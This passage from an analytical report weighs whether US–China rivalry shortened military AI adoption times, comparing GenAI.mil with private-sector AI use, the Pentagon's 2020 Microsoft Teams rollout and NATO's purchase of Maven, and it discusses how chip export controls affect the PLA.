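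These requests show that the PLA wanted the chips after the controls began, but not whether it got them. The laboratory's order also shows why it is hard to stop small users with controls. The larger of its two models has about 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so two chips are enough to load the model. Sixteen chips are far easier to smuggle or find second-hand than the tens of thousands that a company might use to train a leading model.

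For this reason, the controls probably affect the PLA more through the companies that develop Chinese models. McFaul and Bresnick argue that commercial laboratories build China's best models, that many of these were trained on American-designed chips, and that the PLA then asks for the finished models. Fewer chips should slow the laboratories' progress and eventually lead to weaker military systems. The argument is plausible, but it is mostly about how good the systems will be, not how soon they will be deployed. A unit can deploy last year's model on time, and poor data or a lack of trained officers may hold the unit back more than the model does.

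Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the chips matter to the PLA. He has said that the PLA does not need American technology and "simply can't rely" on it, for security reasons. Huang wants to sell chips to China, but he may be partly right. A military would be unwise to put a rival's chips in a missile or a command network that it must maintain during a war. The risk is lower in research, which is what the 2025 requests were for. The PLA may therefore want to use Nvidia chips to develop systems that will eventually run on Chinese ones.

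Beijing is also pushing its buyers and companies away from American hardware. Many PLA requests require domestic technology, and recent official guidance aims to limit Chinese AI laboratories' use of foreign chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run their models on more domestic chips, and Zhipu reportedly trains its models on chips from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Critics of the controls say these steps show that American pressure hastens Chinese self-reliance. But China already wanted to depend less on foreign technology before 2022, and its companies might have bought far more from Nvidia if allowed.

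US export controls can first delay Chinese military adoption and later help end China's dependence on US chips. Suppose a PLA unit could have installed a planning system on Nvidia chips in 2025 but, because of the controls, has to wait until 2027 for enough Huawei hardware and for engineers to adapt the software. If later units can buy Huawei systems without waiting, the controls have also helped to end that dependence. Some of the delay might occur even if Washington lifted its controls, because the PLA's own rules would still require many units to buy Chinese products.

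The available requests do not show how large either effect is. The best evidence would be records of a unit requesting Nvidia chips, failing to get them, and then making the same request for Huawei chips, along with the date those were delivered. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot even assess how widely the PLA uses American chips.

Penalties on suppliers can also cause delays. In the clearest known case, the PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust over falsified documents, an ordinary procurement concern that has little to do with the United States. Rivalry could still make such a ban more disruptive, because a unit that may buy only domestic equipment has fewer alternative suppliers.

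## Has rivalry measurably shortened adoption times?

Bans and export controls show that rivalry can delay adoption. Showing that rivalry has sped up adoption is harder, because it requires comparing the actual lag with the lag that would have occurred without rivalry, which can't be observed. For example, Pentagon staff got Gemini 148 days after Google's award. Rivalry saved 102 days if they would have waited 250 days had China posed no threat, but it saved no time if they would have waited 148 days anyway.

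Proof would therefore require showing that the adoption lag was shorter than it would have been without the rival, all else equal, including the product, the sensitivity of its data, the money available and the officials in charge. Wallace's test for an arms race similarly excludes growth in military spending that has domestic causes.

Rivalry could also shorten the time before a contract is signed. Suppose fear of China led the Pentagon to sign with Google a year earlier, and the remaining work took the usual 148 days. Staff would have got the chatbot a year sooner, but the lag from contract to access would be the same. An analyst should therefore also count from the day a product went on sale. By that measure the Pentagon was not quick, because it opened GenAI.mil 1,105 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

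Nobody can rerun these years without China, but four comparisons give a rough idea of how long adoption might have taken.

### Before and after DeepSeek

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many Americans concluded that China had nearly caught up in AI. If fear of China shortens adoption times, American deployments should have sped up afterwards.

Adoption times did shorten after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but Trump took office the same day. His officials had their own plans for AI and for cutting staff, and American companies released better models over the following months. The Pentagon announced its award to OpenAI 147 days after R1 came out and opened GenAI.mil after 323 days. These dates cannot show whether DeepSeek, the new administration or the better models caused the change.

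The Pentagon was also moving towards generative AI before R1. It created its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell in December 2024, two months after Biden told it to form a working group on buying AI. Civilian agencies had already reported a ninefold increase in their uses of generative AI between 2023 and 2024. Some of the growth in 2025 would probably have happened without DeepSeek or Trump.

In September 2026, James Mazol, the Pentagon research official, credited the growth in AI use to his own administration and the commercial models on GenAI.mil, not to DeepSeek (Harper). The same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham). This suggests that rivalry makes officials unwilling to slow down, but not that it has shortened any particular project.

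There is no good evidence on whether security approvals sped up. Carroll found no baseline for them, so outsiders could not detect even a fall in the average approval time from 12 months to eight. The Pentagon had also made no comparable awards to frontier developers before DeepSeek, so there is no earlier lag to compare with Google's 148 days or OpenAI's 441.

This comparison is inconclusive. A better one would use allied governments that saw the same news from China but did not change leaders that month. The main American orders of 2026 do not name China, so they do not help answer the question.

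### The Pentagon and private employers

Private firms have competitors but no military rivals, so they offer some idea of how fast AI spreads without military rivalry. Surveys of firms do not record the time from contract to access. They do show how many people use AI, though the figure depends heavily on what the survey counts.

| What the survey counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI | 17–20% | December 2025 to May 2026 |
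| Businesses that use AI, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | About 41% | November 2025 |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 |

The lowest figure comes from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI but that these firms had 32 per cent of the employees. The figure for workers comes from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

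Private adoption was already growing quickly: according to Allen, the share of firms using AI rose by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. Later growth is harder to measure because the Census Bureau broadened its survey question that November. The question used to cover AI in "producing goods or services" but now covers any business function, which would include a firm that only drafts emails with a chatbot (Federal Reserve, 2026). Firms can be too optimistic about adoption, as the Pentagon was about Replicator. More than 20 per cent expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, but the actual share was still no higher than 20 per cent in early May.

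The polling company Gallup has the figures most comparable to the Pentagon's, because it asks employees how often they use AI. According to Gallup's tracker of workplace AI, 16 per cent of American employees used it daily in August 2026. A month later, Mazol estimated that about 17 per cent of people at the Pentagon did so "pretty much every day". Gallup's figure for occasional use, 53 per cent, is close to the 57 per cent of Pentagon staff who had ever used GenAI.mil.

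The Pentagon seems to have caught up with other employers rather than overtaken them. Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* that 28 per cent of public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year by the second quarter of 2024. Mazol estimates that only 2 or 3 per cent of Pentagon staff used generative AI about six months later, although that leaves out people who used public chatbots without permission. Fast growth from such a low base could come from fear of China, but it could also come from an employer providing a tool that people elsewhere already use.

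The Pentagon's result looks worse given that everyone there could use GenAI.mil, while only 49 per cent of the employees in Gallup's survey said their organisation had integrated AI. If all the survey's daily users worked for those organisations, about a third of the staff there used AI every day, nearly twice the Pentagon's share. The true figure is probably lower, because some people use AI at work without their employer's help.

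The main confounder is the mix of jobs. Gallup found that 44 per cent of employees in technology and 29 per cent in finance used AI daily, compared with 8 to 17 per cent in seven other industries. The Pentagon employs accountants and programmers as well as mechanics and infantry, so it is unclear which industries to compare it with. Government as a whole has more office jobs than the private sector, but Makridis found little difference in AI use between them in late 2025, when 21 per cent of public-sector employees and 25 per cent of private-sector employees used AI at least several times a week.

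Management may matter more than rivalry or the type of employer. In public organisations that had adopted AI, 65 per cent of employees whose managers strongly supported it were frequent users, against 37 per cent where support was low. The gap in private organisations was wider, at 80 per cent against 44. Some managers probably support AI because it already suits their team's work, so their support probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the gap makes it plausible that Hegseth's order to use GenAI.mil caused adoption, whatever his reason for giving it.

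Private use also appears to be shallow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that more than 80 per cent of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 per cent had at least half. Among employees whose organisations had adopted AI, just 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such shallow use, which resembles the Pentagon's average of about two prompts per user a week.

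On these figures, the Pentagon did not adopt office AI faster than private employers. The report of more than 2 million GenAI.mil users in one week could change that conclusion. If it counts each person once, about two-thirds of the Pentagon's staff used the platform that week, while 32 per cent of American employees used AI a few times a week or more. The Pentagon would then be well ahead, though this would not show that rivalry with China was the reason.

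### The 2020 rollout of Microsoft Teams

The Pentagon has quickly given a million people new software before, without pressure from a rival. In March 2020 the coronavirus pandemic sent most of its office staff home, where they needed to hold meetings and share files. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon shattered speed record to give 1 million people remote work tools* (2021) describes how a small team set up a version of Microsoft Teams with little more than chat and video calls.

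The Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, asked for a collaboration platform on 17 March 2020. A team had test accounts working by 20 March and pilot users by 25 March, and began the rollout on 27 March. At its fastest, the team added 250,000 accounts in a single day.

Early counts of accounts greatly overstated use. By 13 April 2020 the Pentagon had created 900,000 accounts for its remote-work service, but only 78,000 people had active logins, less than 9 per cent of the number of accounts, according to Federal Times' *Pentagon rolls out remote work environment in record time* (2020). *DOD Seeing Enormous Jump in Telework, Remote Collaboration* (Vergun, 2020) put the total at more than 3.2 million accounts in late July. In October a senior official said that over a million people were using the service, according to a Defense Department news report, so roughly two-thirds of the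 accounts may have been idle.

| | Microsoft Teams | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Request on 17 March 2020 | Google's award on 14 July 2025 |
| Opened to staff | 27 March 2020 | 9 December 2025 |
| Lag | 10 days | 148 days |
| Users after about 290 days | About 1.3 million | 1.7 million had ever used it |
| Security level | Impact Level 2 | Impact Level 5 |

Teams reached its first users far sooner than Gemini did, even though the day count for Teams starts from a request rather than a contract. After about 290 days, the two services had similar numbers of users, though the Teams figure may include only current users.

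The most obvious reason to doubt the comparison is that the first version of Teams had a lower security approval than GenAI.mil. It was approved only for unclassified information that was not critical to a mission. The Pentagon planned to replace it with a more secure version in the summer of 2021, about 15 months after launch. Google's 148 days is much shorter, but staff already had a working version of Teams, so the Pentagon had less reason to rush the replacement.

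The Defense Department also sacrificed some security for speed. DoD OIG's *DODIG-2023-079* (2023), a press release from the Pentagon's inspector general, announced an audit that found parts of the department had not completed required cybersecurity steps before deploying collaboration tools during the pandemic. The audit covered such tools across the department, so these failures may not have involved the main Teams service. It does suggest that urgency in general leads to weak testing, and that finding weak testing in an AI project would not be enough to blame rivalry with China.

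The pandemic also created an immediate need for telework and brought money to pay for it. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon, 44 Million Chats Later, Ponders a Teleworking Future* (2020) reported that the department was spending $324 million in stimulus money on telework, including laptops and network capacity. People who could not go to the office needed Teams or a similar tool to meet their colleagues, whereas someone who disliked GenAI.mil could still write a memo without it.

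Deasy estimated that a normal rollout of Teams would have taken "the better part of a year". If that means nine months, Google's lag of about five months was shorter than normal, which is the best hint in these comparisons that something sped up GenAI.mil. The cause could have been rivalry, or it could have been the pandemic, because officials said in 2021 that the Teams rollout had given them a playbook for deploying software faster. OpenAI's lag of more than 14 months makes it hard to argue that the Pentagon now moves quickly in general.

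The Teams rollout shows that the Pentagon can deploy office software quickly without pressure from a foreign rival. It is at most weak evidence that rivalry shortened Google's lag, because Deasy was estimating the normal time and the two products needed different levels of security.

### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) bought a NATO version of Maven from Palantir on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) says that the purchase took only six months from outlining the requirement, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. In comments that the British think tank RUSI republished from the Financial Times' *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), an analyst named Sylvia called this "insane by defence standards" and said that buying, certifying and deploying such software typically takes years.

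Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, expected to start using Maven within 30 days of the April announcement, or about 50 days after the purchase. NATO declared "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, 454 days after the purchase, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). A separate board approved the system for everything from exercises to real missions on NATO's classified network. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* gives the same date but omits "technical".

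When NATO announced the milestone, it still had to extend the software across the headquarters below Allied Command Operations. The NATO corps headquarters in Italy, which was leading the alliance's rapid reaction force, completed a Maven course for its staff only in January 2026 (NRDC-ITA, 2026). So 454 days is the lag to a finished technical system, and some staff had access much earlier while others were still waiting.

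No American lag is exactly comparable to NATO's. The closest is probably the Marine Corps' lag of 412 days between its first Maven licence and access for every command. The service-wide agreement that Vincent reported took effect 101 days after NATO's declaration. The Marines' lag was slightly shorter than NATO's, but they had to extend software that other American forces already used, while NATO had to install it on its own servers.

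Security approval times offer another rough comparison. In AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, said his team had received authority to operate on the secure network in under six months. None of the Pentagon decision-makers in the mid-2026 survey reported a time that short. David called his team's time a record, so it was not typical of NATO, and he had an interest in making his project look fast.

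NATO's task force had eight people when Maven reached full capability. SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports that the system had more than 10,000 users in the alliance by then or soon after, about a tenth of the American total. NATO did not say how many people were meant to have it, so the totals do not show which organisation had gone further in adopting it.

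Russia's war in Ukraine is the obvious threat to NATO, although the alliance's purchase notice names no adversary. The task force's AI chief, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, told SIGNAL Media that some of the world's most combat-experienced soldiers were in hostile countries and that sharing data could help the alliance make up for that. The comparison can therefore test whether rivalry with China in particular shortened adoption times, but not whether military threats in general do.

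NATO's purchase of Maven is not an independent test either. The Pentagon had been developing the product since 2017, and two US Army officers led the work. If rivalry with China had sped up Maven's development, NATO would have benefited too. There were, however, reasons to expect a largely European alliance to be slower. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps in AI adoption between American and European workplaces, due partly to differences in the kinds of workers and firms.

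Distrust of the supplier may yet slow adoption in Europe. AFCEA reports that the Dutch parliament called for an alternative to Palantir within two years and that France tested its own AI-powered command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise. A French general asked whether his country should adopt Maven "blindly". These countries worry about depending on an ally, so rivalry with Russia does not explain their choice.

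NATO's experience suggests that a military organisation whose main threat is not China can buy and install targeting software about as quickly as an American service. It does not show how long NATO would have taken if Russia had not invaded Ukraine.

### Statistical studies

Four comparisons are too few for statistical analysis, and researchers did not choose them at random. A statistical study would compare many countries or projects to test whether those facing a stronger rival adopted technology sooner, after allowing for wealth, prices and other causes.

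In a broad 2021 study of this kind, the political scientists Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad examined about two centuries of technology adoption across countries. They found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. They argue that competition makes leaders fear attack or coercion, which gives them a reason to promote new technology. This supports the general idea behind the first view.

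The study does not isolate AI, however, and it predates ChatGPT. It also measures how power is distributed across the international system, not how threatened one government feels by another. Even if countries adopted railways faster in a more competitive century, that would not show how many days fear of China takes off a software approval.

The Gallup and Census Bureau surveys have the opposite problem, because they measure AI use but include no questions about foreign rivals, and most of their respondents have no reason to think about one at work. Neither kind of research estimates how much US–China rivalry has shortened AI adoption times.

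Historians can sometimes attribute a military technology to rivalry without statistics. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, for example, Scharre writes that Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly out of fear of French work on poison gas, a competition that he says left soldiers worse off. Such judgements depend on records of what officials feared and when they acted, and most of those records for AI are still secret.

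### Records that would decide the matter

Dated security authorizations would be the most useful records. For each product, an analyst would need to know when the review began, when officials approved it and when the first users got access. The records should also cover projects that officials cancelled or have not yet approved.

With enough such records, an analyst could compare how authorization times changed at the Pentagon and at civilian agencies. Suppose the typical Pentagon time fell from 14 months to eight after 2024, while the typical civilian time fell from 12 months to nine. Both groups had better products and the same president, which could explain a three-month drop in each. The Pentagon's additional three-month drop would be a first estimate of the effect of military pressure. That estimate could be too low, because the race with China also influenced civilian agencies, or too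 high if the Iran war sped up the Pentagon's approvals.

The Pentagon could test the effect of rivalry by comparing Maven usage logs from two commands. Indo-Pacific Command plans for a war with China, while Southern Command covers Latin America, but both answer to the same secretary and can use the same version of Maven. If rivalry speeds up adoption, Indo-Pacific Command staff should have become regular users sooner after getting access than Southern Command staff did. The comparison would need logs from before the war with Iran, one definition of a regular user, and people in similar jobs. Better networks or more training in the Pacific could still explain part of any difference.

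Budget documents could show whether officials paid for earlier delivery because of China. A mention of China is not enough, since officials may add it to win support for something they already wanted. Stronger evidence would be one year's budget that schedules a system for 2029, followed by another that adds money to deliver it in 2027 and cites a particular Chinese system as the reason. Delivery in 2027 would then suggest that rivalry had saved up to two years, provided the original date was realistic.

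For China, even the basic dates of delivery and first use are missing. Delivery receipts, acceptance tests and repeat orders would show which of the PLA's requests led to working systems, and training records would show when units began to use them. Without delivery dates from before and after American deployments, such as the use of Maven in the Iran war, nobody outside China can tell whether PLA units received their software sooner afterward.
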